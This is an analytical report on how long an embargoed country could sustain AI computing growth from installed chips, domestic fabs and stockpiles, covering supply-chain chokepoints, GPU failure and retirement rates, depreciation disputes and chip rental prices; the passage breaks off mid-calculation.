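# How long an embargoed country could keep growing on the chips, fabs and stockpiles it already has

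## What an embargo cuts off and what stays inside the country

In an embargo on AI hardware, supplier countries refuse to sell another country the chips that train and run AI models, or the machines, services and materials it would need to make its own. China has been under a partial embargo for years. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the United States began with controls on chipmaking equipment and on particular companies, extended them to advanced AI chips in general in October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened them since. The United States could end up in a similar position, because it designs most of the world's AI chips but depends mainly on Taiwan to make them.

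An embargo stops imports but leaves the country with the chips already running in its data centers, the chip factories on its soil and the goods in its warehouses. These buffers delay the embargo's effect. Which of them still work depends on exactly what the suppliers withhold.

### How an AI chip comes about

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data, and both rest on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei.

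The dies come from a fab, a factory that works on thin, round silicon wafers. According to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government book on the industry, machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with light-sensitive photoresist and project a circuit pattern onto it through a mask. Other machines etch away the unprotected film and implant atoms in the silicon to form transistors. They then add many layers of copper wiring, polishing each one flat before adding the next. After a first test on the wafer, a packaging plant cuts out the good dies, assembles them and tests the result. Chipmaking takes more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Other factories then mount the finished chips on boards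 and build these into servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that this last stage takes place in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centers, such as Mexico, and is hard to trace because it involves so many components.

No country does all of this. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, puts its share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. HBM comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, it made up about two-thirds of the component cost of a leading AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three makers had effectively sold out. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines,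 which print the finest patterns. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in most other tools. Japanese firms are also major suppliers of blank wafers and photoresist, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products sell the high-purity gases.

Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports that the United States has 51% of global chip design and 47% of manufacturing equipment, but 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. The United States therefore depends on other countries, including China. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China, reports that electronics sold all over the world contain Chinese circuit boards, and warns that the United States may soon need China's simpler chips too.

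China has a more complete chip supply chain at home, though a weaker one. SMIC, its largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), earned 5.1% of world foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 72.3% for TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States, measured across the whole economy rather than AI alone.

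### Where the chips are now

A country's largest buffer is the computing power it has already installed, which varies widely between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, looked at clusters of chips instead of shipments and gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The methods differ too much for the gap between 15% and 10% to count as a trend, but the results are of the same order of magnitude.

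In an embargo, the location of chips matters more than who owns them. Five American cloud companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, but any of it located abroad is not strictly part of the US buffer. Chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centers are likewise outside China's buffer. Current US rules generally allow these rentals, according to Epoch AI's work on smuggling, but a deeper embargo could end them immediately. Smuggled chips are already in China and stay there. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). That would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

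### Four depths of embargo

Suppliers can cut deeper or less deep into the chain. In the table below, each row adds a ban to those above it.

| The embargo covers | What the country still has |
|---|---|
| Finished chips | Its installed chips, and fabs that it can still expand with imported tools |
| Also new chipmaking tools | Its installed chips, and fabs at roughly their present size |
| Also servicing and parts | Its installed chips, and fabs for as long as local engineers and stored parts keep the tools running |
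| Also process materials | Its installed chips, and whatever the fabs can make from stored or home-made materials |

A ban on finished chips does little if the country can buy the parts and assemble them. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. An effective chip embargo therefore has to cover logic dies and HBM, as the American one now does. A stockpile of dies that arrived earlier, called a die bank, can keep a packaging plant running even after the fabs have stopped, if there is also HBM to package with them.

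Once new tools stop arriving, existing fabs may still raise output by wasting fewer wafers or by moving capacity from phone chips to AI chips, but they cannot grow much unless domestic toolmakers replace the lost imports. A ban on servicing also affects the tools the country already has. Chipmaking machines need calibration, repair, replacement parts and software support, much of it from the original maker, so output would probably decline gradually rather than stop all at once. Fabs also use up process materials with every wafer. When an essential photoresist or gas runs out and no substitute exists, the production lines that need it stop, even if the machines still work.

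Real controls do not always follow this order. The United States and its allies already withhold EUV machines from China, but ASML has kept selling China immersion DUV scanners, an older type that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House of Representatives bill, would have Washington press its allies to adopt countrywide tool controls and refuse to service tools at listed fabs. The Dutch government is resisting it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. Materials can also come under controls before servicing does. The consultancy Deloitte says some input materials already face export controls, and names specialty gases such as silane and minerals such as gallium and germanium as further points of friction.

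### Stock and flow

At every depth of embargo the installed chips keep running. They are the *stock*. What an embargo attacks is the *flow*, the new chips that the country adds each year. The two are linked by a simple rule:

next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + new chips

Here δ is the loss rate, the share of the stock that permanently leaves service each year because chips fail or their owners retire them.

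If an embargo cuts off only the supply of new chips, the country can still answer the same queries and train the same models with the chips it has. It loses the growth that new chips would have brought, which is currently large. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, more than 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, and a country that received no new chips for twelve months would miss out on more computing power than it had at the start.

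Installed chips are a stock of computing power, while fabs, spare parts and process materials let the country keep making new chips, possibly for a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses the same distinction for a different purpose. It would presume approval for sales of AI chips between member states, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country that built up its own production and then left the treaty could go on making chips for many years.

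A stockpile of dies or memory adds to a country's chip supply only until it runs out, since each piece can be used only once. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled in large amounts of foreign logic wafers and HBM in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company used much of this supply in 2025 and will use up the rest in 2026.

### Growing and keeping pace

Growth can mean either that the country's total computing power rises or that the country keeps pace with rivals who can still buy chips. By the rule above, total computing power rises as long as new chips outnumber losses, which is not hard for a country with working fabs and durable chips. But even a large supply of new chips may fall far short of what the country needs to keep pace.

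A made-up case shows how a country's computing power can keep growing yet fall far behind a rival's. Suppose an embargoed country has 100 units of computing power, loses 5% of its stock each year and has fabs that add 15 units a year. Its stock rises to 110 units after one year, 119.5 after two and about 128.5 after three. Growth would continue for decades but slow as the stock approached 300 units, where the yearly loss would equal the 15 units added. Now suppose a rival also starts with 100 units, but its stock grows 2.6-fold a year. After three years the rival has about 1,760 units, and the embargoed country has about 7% as much, despite growing every year.

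Huawei's production is also growing but remains small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much. Epoch AI thinks the share could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM to work with. These figures cover yearly output, not the total computing power in either country. They also compare the chips' specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the gap wider in practice.

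### Could a leading country go it alone?

How long a country's buffers last matters beyond the present dispute over China. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He argues that once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, and an early lead would widen. Other countries could respond by trading among themselves and growing as one bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to pull away. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States, which now produces about a quarter, could pass half through its lead in AI.

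He then raises the objection that no country is self-sufficient. His main example is that a United States cut off from trade might have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips.

Davidson replies that this would reduce an isolated leader's output but wouldn't make isolation impossible. If a leader with more than half of world output suddenly stopped trading, and output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, the leader's share would stay the same and it could still outgrow the rest. If economies were by then doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It might even avoid the loss by using its strong position to negotiate a favourable trade deal, or by withdrawing from trade gradually, so that its output grows more slowly but never falls.

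The threefold fall is an illustration, and Davidson calls the whole essay speculative. The fall is much larger than those in older forecasts. TechSpot describes a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report that forecast an 11% fall in US output if chips from Taiwan stopped coming. But that forecast was for an economy in which AI did little of the work, and the loss could be much greater where AI does most of it.

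The reply's claim that everyone suffers equally is one of its weaker points. If a leader with 60% of world output saw its output fall threefold while the others' output held steady, its share would drop to a third, and the others together would produce more than it did. Governments that impose an embargo hope for something like this, although they lose the embargoed country as a customer and supplier.

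The chips, fabs and stockpiles a country already has determine how far output falls and how soon. Installed chips go on working, so output that depends on them need not drop when imports stop. If the fabs also keep running, even a sudden embargo may at first resemble Davidson's gradual withdrawal, with slower growth instead of an immediate collapse. The country then has until these buffers run down to build replacements for what it used to import, which for the most advanced lithography means repeating ASML's work.

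## How often installed AI chips fail for good

The made-up country in the previous section lost 5% of its chips a year. If chips leave service at a steady rate δ, half are gone after about ln 2 / δ ≈ 0.69 / δ years. That half-life is 35 years at a loss rate of 2%, 14 years at 5% and just over two years at 30%. Published figures span this range, so a country's installed chips could be a buffer for decades or for a couple of years.

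Most of the disagreement over failure rates comes from counting different things. Operators of AI clusters log every fault that stops a job, but few publish how many chips they discard. The rates in this section exclude working chips that owners retire to save money.

### How chips and boards wear out

A GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells) heats up when it works and cools when its workload drops. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, so each cycle strains the joints between them, and eventually a joint may crack. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It lists contacts damaged by heat cycles, along with loose connections, as common reasons for a GPU to stop communicating with its server.

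A GPU's board also carries many small resistors, capacitors and voltage regulators. When one of these fails, it can disable the GPU even if its silicon still works.

A chip's memory can also wear out. Its HBM stores data in rows of cells, and error-correcting circuits fix single wrong bits. If a row produces worse errors, the GPU replaces it with one of a limited number of spare rows, which is called row remapping. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the Korean software company Lablup on a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, eight replacements for uncorrectable errors in one bank of memory trigger a warning that the GPU needs replacing. A data center can't simply change the memory, because it sits inside the chip's package.

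Failure rates usually follow what engineers call a bathtub curve as hardware ages. They start high, as defects from manufacturing and installation show up, then drop to a low level at which failures are more or less random, and rise again when parts wear out. On Delta, most of the severe memory faults appeared while staff were still testing the machine, and a single GPU produced 99% of the most common kind. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training cluster built from newly introduced AI chips, reports that the share available for work rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last. It credits much of the gain to better fault-handling software, so weak hardware dropping out can explain only part of it.

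A single δ replaces this curve with a constant loss rate, which is a bigger simplification for an embargoed country than for others. Rapid growth keeps the world's stock of AI chips young, so most field data describe chips that are far from worn out. Under an embargo the stock ages, and its loss rate might fall at first, once the weak chips have failed, and rise later. Nobody knows when the rise would start for an H100, because nobody has run one for ten years.

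### Interruptions, repairs and losses

An interruption stops a job, but the hardware can continue after a restart. A repairable fault keeps a server out of use until somebody resets it, reseats a card or replaces a part. A permanent loss removes a chip from the stock, and only this kind of loss belongs in δ.

When a GPU on Delta fails, staff let the other jobs on its server finish, reboot the server and run a health check. The server returns to service if it passes, and otherwise stays out until staff replace the GPU. Cui and colleagues put the average time to service a failed server at 0.3 hours, which is too short for most of these failures to have needed new parts. Many faults don't involve chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 46% of maintenance tickets in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs to software, 13% to the building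 and its environment, and 41% to hardware of every kind.

A widely repeated failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, comes from Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article on the news site Tom's Hardware. It uses Meta's records from training its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected disruptions. It traced 148 of them to GPUs, including the links between them, and 72 to their HBM. The sum is then:

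(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09 a year

Shilov multiplies the 9% annual rate by three to get 27% after three years (compounding would give about 25%). But the 220 events Meta counted are interruptions to a training run that keeps thousands of chips in step and stops when any one of them fails. The total therefore includes GPUs that went back to work after a reset, and it counts a GPU that failed twice as two events. Since nearly every chip that died during the run would also have stopped it, 9% is closer to a ceiling on permanent failures in that cluster than to an estimate of them. The chips were fairly new, so the figure is weak evidence about older ones.

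The same calculation gives much higher figures for other clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The clusters had 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days. Each server holds eight GPUs, so if every failure had destroyed one GPU, the clusters would have lost 30% and 11% of their GPUs a year. But these failures include broken network links and inaccessible file systems. The first cluster's rate also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the period. A driver bug, a new health check and a few servers with bad network links raised it at different times.

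Kokolis and colleagues separate transient faults from permanent ones, which need repair or replacement by a vendor, but they don't publish a rate for permanent faults. They report only that staff swapped GPUs about three times as often on the first cluster as on the second, and suggest that heavier workloads may be the reason. Both clusters used the same GPUs in the same type of server, so how an owner uses its chips may change the loss rate threefold.

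Delta's records allow a closer estimate of actual losses. The earlier study logged 63,253 errors on 848 GPUs in 855 days, or about 32 errors per GPU per year. But very few GPUs had severe memory faults: six had errors too large to correct, four ran out of spare rows, and four had errors that spread beyond the affected program. Even if these were 14 different GPUs and all were scrapped, the loss would be 0.7% a year, not counting GPUs lost to other causes.

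In a follow-up, *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) compared Delta's 448 A100s with 608 newer H100s over 11.7 million GPU-hours. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100, mostly because it has more memory. Their figures imply one such error about every ten years on an H100 and every 32 years on an A100. The recovery mechanisms handled 92% of the errors on H100s, so fewer than one H100 in 100 would have an unhandled memory error each year, and a reset may clear some of those. Other parts of the H100 were more reliable than the A100's. For example, the team recorded no faults in the links between H100s. However, the H100 data cover only 146 days, and the team warns that row remapping is becoming inadequate for the larger memory.

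Lablup's report has the most recent field data, from 504 Blackwell B200s that trained a language model in late 2025. The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, an annual rate of 22 failures per 100 GPUs. Several came from one server, which failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November, returning to work after each of the first two failures. The report describes one GPU that staff had to replace after it used up 254 spare memory rows and then disappeared from the system. One replacement in 55 days is equivalent to replacing 1.3% of the GPUs a year, though there may have been others that the report doesn't describe.

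*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a trial under embargo conditions. The researchers built a cluster entirely from used parts, including 128 V100s, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2018, and ran it for a year without vendor support. Resets cleared 50 of the 58 incidents. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper reports a failure rate of 6.25% a year, which is all eight replacements divided by the 128 GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone is 0.8%, but with only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be around 4%. The researchers had also stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and removed the weak ones.

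The table shows how far the number of recorded events exceeds the number of chips known to be lost.

| Cluster | What the operators counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year | Known GPU losses per 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 run (H100) | Stops traced to GPUs or their memory | 9 | Not given |
| Meta, first research cluster (A100) | Infrastructure failures of all kinds | 30 | Not given |
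| Meta, second research cluster (A100) | Infrastructure failures of all kinds | 11 | Not given |
| Lablup (B200) | Failures of GPUs and servers, and slowdowns | 22 | At least 1.3 |
| Cao and colleagues (V100) | All incidents that affected service | 45 | 0.8 |
| Delta (A40 and A100) | Logged GPU errors | About 3,200 | At most 0.7 from severe memory faults |

### The Titan record

None of these clusters ran long enough to show how GPUs age, but Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, did. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers its 18,688 GPUs over six productive years, a total of more than 100,000 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one GPU installed for one year).

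The team used survival analysis, a method from medical research. It follows each GPU until it fails or the record ends, and counts a GPU still working at the end as having lasted at least that long. Averaging the lifetimes of only the failed GPUs would underestimate how long GPUs last.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) had to rework Titan's GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. According to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, ORNL's summary of the study, GPUs began to fail in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their boards. Failures depended strongly on heat. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and GPUs higher up were more likely to fail. Use mattered too, as GPUs failed more often in the parts of the machine that the scheduling software gave more work.

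*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, gives survival rates from the study's charts. Over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom third of the cabinets survived three years, a loss of less than 2% a year. In that section, more than 90% of the GPUs nearest the cold air survived six years, compared with over 60% of those at the top, a loss of about 8% a year. GPUs of the same model, a short distance apart in one well-cooled section, could therefore fail at rates that differed by a factor of four or more, and survival was worse in the sections above.

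Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a far more pessimistic figure, also based on Titan. *GATE* is an economic model in which investment builds up a stock of computing power that gradually automates human work. It puts the annual loss of that stock at 30%. At that rate, only about a third of the GPUs would survive three years, and Titan would have lost some 5,600 a year.

The gap probably comes from which GPUs each estimate includes. An average over the whole machine includes the hot upper sections and the boards with the bad resistor, and it rises further if every GPU that staff removed during a rework counts as a permanent failure. The best-cooled GPUs show how long the hardware can last with good cooling and sound parts. The choice of GPUs has little effect in a model of rapid growth, because new chips soon outnumber old ones whatever the loss rate. For a country that gets few new chips, it changes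 the estimated half-life of the stock from decades to about two years.

A rate of 0.3 better describes a bad episode than a normal year. Random failures average out over a large fleet, whereas a faulty part affects every board that carries it, often at around the same time. Oak Ridge could have its boards reworked, but an embargoed country whose data centers relied on one or two foreign chip models would have to find and replace the bad part without the maker's help.

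### Where "one to three years" comes from

In October 2024 Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware that data center GPUs last one to two years under normal workloads, and three at most. His source was a Twitter post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, quoting an unnamed person described as a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov wrote that he couldn't verify the architect's identity. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the story on 31 October and credited Tom's Hardware, so it is not an independent source.

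Goedecke traced the post and thinks it came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. These insiders get more work if they sound confident. The person quoted says "I think" and gives no data, although someone with access to Google's failure records could presumably have cited them.

The evidence against a three-year limit is better, but it doesn't provide a loss rate. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Nvidia began making A100s in 2020. These statements rule out a general three-year limit, but many chips could still have failed along the way. Even if 30% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 6% of a batch would still be running after eight years, and a server can stay in service while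 its owner replaces the GPUs inside.

Two other examples from Goedecke are more useful. Oak Ridge ran Summit, Titan's successor, with more than 27,000 V100 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and he found no sign that it had bought a second set. At a 30% annual failure rate, it would have needed about 8,000 replacements a year. A Hacker News commenter wrote that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. This comment is anonymous and no better sourced than the architect's, but it at least gives a figure for dead GPUs.

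### What an embargo changes

Normally, a customer whose GPU dies under warranty sends it back and gets another one, so the customer's stock doesn't shrink. An embargo ends these replacements and much of the repair work that only the maker can do. Owners of smuggled chips presumably already go without both.

How many chips an embargoed country loses for good depends on how many faults local engineers can fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM for hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. That adds up to 24% to 60% a year. These figures cover hardware in general, so they don't show how many GPUs fail permanently. But faults that can be repaired only with the vendor's help become permanent losses once that help ends.

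A GPU can also become unusable when the parts around it fail. Cao and colleagues lost five CPUs for every GPU. Network equipment seems to hold up better. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where each month 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail and 0.051% of the switches have a serious error or crash. Those rates come to about 0.6–0.7% a year, though a dead switch can cut off many working GPUs at once. China makes its own servers, power supplies and network equipment, so it should be able to replace these parts more easily than GPUs, at least where a domestic version fits a foreign system.

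An owner can also strip broken servers to repair others. Suppose a country has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. In one year 5% of the GPUs die, scattered at random, and 3% of the servers break down for other reasons. If nobody moves any parts, only about 640 servers still work with all eight GPUs. But 7,600 working GPUs remain, and 970 working servers to put them in. If engineers can move parts freely, the number of full servers depends only on the scarcest part. Here that is the GPUs, which can fill 950 servers, so the country loses 5% of its full servers instead of 36%.

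In practice, parts can't be swapped that freely. They have to match, which favours large fleets of a single model over a mix of smuggled and older chips. Some newer designs also have fewer separable parts. The H100s in Delta, for example, are each tightly coupled to a CPU in one unit, so a fault in either one may put the other out of use. Worn-out HBM can't be replaced separately from its GPU. Stripping servers for parts also takes skilled people, and Cao and colleagues point out that an owner without vendor support has to develop its own expertise in diagnosis and repair or accept more replacements.

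Software licences can also keep repaired servers out of use. After a hardware replacement in Lablup's cluster, the GPU licences weren't renewed, and the repaired servers couldn't rejoin the pool for hours. The companies solved this by changing the type of licence, which a supplier under orders to enforce an embargo might refuse to do.

A country that expects no new chips can also treat its old ones more gently. Titan's record suggests that better cooling and an even spread of work would help. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes servers that repeatedly lose contact with a GPU, one of them three times in ten months. It suggests giving such servers short jobs that are easy to repeat, or lowering their clock speeds. Lablup's operators similarly gave suspect servers small jobs and kept them out of the main training run, where one slow server would have held up all the others. Monitoring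 software can also warn operators before a GPU fails. For the failures it caught, the system that Sun and colleagues tested at ByteDance gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours, depending on the type of fault. That is enough time to move the work elsewhere and inspect the GPU, though it may not be enough to save it.

Lowering a GPU's clock speed or giving it easier jobs to make it last longer also reduces the work it does. An owner who can buy replacements will usually run its chips hard. Under an embargo, it may be worth giving up some computing power now to have more in five years.

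### A low, a middle and a high loss rate

The rates below cover only permanent losses, after local repair and stripping broken units for parts, and are averaged over a fleet and several years. They are estimates based on judgment, because no published study has followed modern AI chips running without the maker's support to the end of their lives.

| | Loss rate (δ) | Half-life | Share left after five years |
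|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% a year | 35 years | 90% |
| Middle | 5% a year | 14 years | 77% |
| High | 10% a year | 7 years | 59% |

The low rate assumes good cooling, competent repair and no serious defect. Titan's best-cooled GPUs failed slightly less often than this for three years. Known losses in the V100 and B200 clusters are lower still, but those clusters are small and ran for a year or less.

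The middle rate of 5% lies between the rates for the best and worst positions in Titan's bottom section. It's a little above the university cluster's 4%, to allow for faults that only the maker could have repaired. Modern GPUs also use far more power than Titan's did, which is another reason not to plan on the low rate.

The high rate is slightly above the 9% from the Llama 3 run, which is equivalent to counting every interruption in that run as a permanent failure. Poor cooling, age or a lack of repair skills could push a fleet's failure rate that high. The rate would also be that high if IBM's lower figure of 2% a month applied to GPUs and local engineers failed to fix two in every five faults.

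Losses of 30% a year are possible if a defect like Titan's resistor runs through a whole generation of chips. This is better treated as a separate risk than as a fourth steady rate, because one such year would destroy about as many chips as seven years at 5%.

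## When a working chip is retired

Loss rates of 2% to 10% a year cover only chips that fail for good. Where new chips are on sale, owners also retire many chips that still work. Microsoft's cloud service Azure planned to retire its machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after the chips came out. Its V100 machines followed in 2025, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch. Individual chips may have served for less time, since Azure probably installed some well after launch. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*, which gives these dates, attributes most of an old chip's loss of value to newer technology rather than failing hardware.

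A newer chip does more work per watt and per dollar. Because a data center has limited power and floor space, each old chip takes up power and space that a better one could use. An owner can refill the same building several times, since buildings last much longer than servers. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft now expects its data center buildings to last 25 years instead of 15, while it expects its servers to last two to six.

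While the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, these retirements hardly affect the total, because chips more than five years old make up less than 1% of it. In an embargoed country, they could reduce the stock more than failures do. Suppose a country's stock had grown 2.6-fold a year until imports stopped, and its owners kept retiring every chip at the age of six. Ignoring failures, about 62% of the original stock would still be running five years after imports stopped, and none of it a year later. If the owners instead kept every chip until it failed, and 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 74% would be left after six years.

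### Accounting life, market value and useful life

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost in the accounts. Its market value is what a buyer would pay for it today, which rental prices roughly indicate. Its useful life lasts as long as its work is worth more than it costs to run.

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company records as an expense each year. Sean (2026) calculates in *GPU Depreciation Explained* that servers costing $1 billion add $333 million a year to expenses over a three-year life, but only $167 million over six years. The company spends the same cash and gets the same work from the chips either way. The lives below come from Sean's survey of the latest annual reports. None of the companies lists AI chips separately, so the figures cover ordinary servers too.

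| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Some equipment cut from six years to five in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment raised to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five years in 2023 |

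On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened it for some of its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of AI development, and its change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. Meta (2025) expected its change to cut depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

### The dispute over six years

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, *What happens to old AI chips?*, 2025). Burry thinks AI chips last two or three years, while Nvidia defends a figure of four to six (AFP, *AI's $400 bn problem*, 2025).

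Cooper (2026) replies in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that an accounting life is a company's estimate of how long it will use a machine, so two companies with different plans can reasonably give the same machine different lives. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years also subtracts the expected resale price before it spreads the cost, which narrows the difference in yearly expense. If a company's estimate proves too long, it has to report the loss later. Amazon took charges of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. If Amazon has never retired an A100 server, as the head of its cloud business said, that equipment can't have included any.

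*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what a chip earns for its owner from what it would cost to buy the same computing power today. That cost falls with every new generation, so a chip can be obsolete while it still runs perfectly well.

In an embargoed country, that second figure would rise instead of falling, because nobody could legally import an equivalent chip. Burry could therefore be right about American companies' accounts even though an embargoed country could use the same chips for ten years.

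### What old chips rent for

Nvidia defends long chip lifetimes by arguing that old chips pass to new users. theCUBE Research describes a "value cascade", in which a chip trains large models for its first two years, answers users' queries for the next two, then moves to less demanding work.

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) disputes this in *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from December 2025. He argues that there are too few buyers of used chips to absorb Nvidia's output, and that each new generation lowers what they will pay. Rental prices seemed to support him. The H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to $2.10, and the older A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that these prices covered little more than running costs, and that the hardware was practically free. In an earlier CITP post, *Lifespan of AI Chips*, he had also argued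 that the chips wear out within three years. He relied on the same anonymous Google architect as Shilov for that claim, but not for his argument about obsolescence.

Since then rents have gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. By September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. In mid-October transactions averaged $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The most recent figure, for 28 November, is $2.95, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These prices are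 measured in different ways, so small differences between them mean little, but all those since September are well above the $2.10 in Kshirsagar's note.

Demand for the A100 has grown as well. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that customers were renting 90% of the listed A100s in September 2026, up from 74% in March, while the price for immediate use rose by 20%. Ornn also puts the hourly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the one-month price, although the design would be more than eleven years old when such a contract ended. The five-year price is an analyst's estimate rather than an actual offer, and Ornn's business benefits from an active market for old chips.

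In the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) attributes the recovery in H100 rents to a shortage of newer chips, which led companies to use H100s instead. An embargo would create a much deeper shortage of the same kind. The parallel isn't exact, because demand for AI was also soaring in 2026, and rents could fall again once supply catches up. An embargoed country would get new chips only from its own fabs.

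### When to switch a chip off

An owner who already has a chip should keep it running for as long as its work is worth more than the cost of running it. The purchase price doesn't matter, because the money is gone either way. Take a chip that draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling, and electricity at 8 cents per kWh:

1.4 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 12,300 kWh a year

12,300 kWh × $0.08 ≈ $980 a year, or about 11 cents an hour

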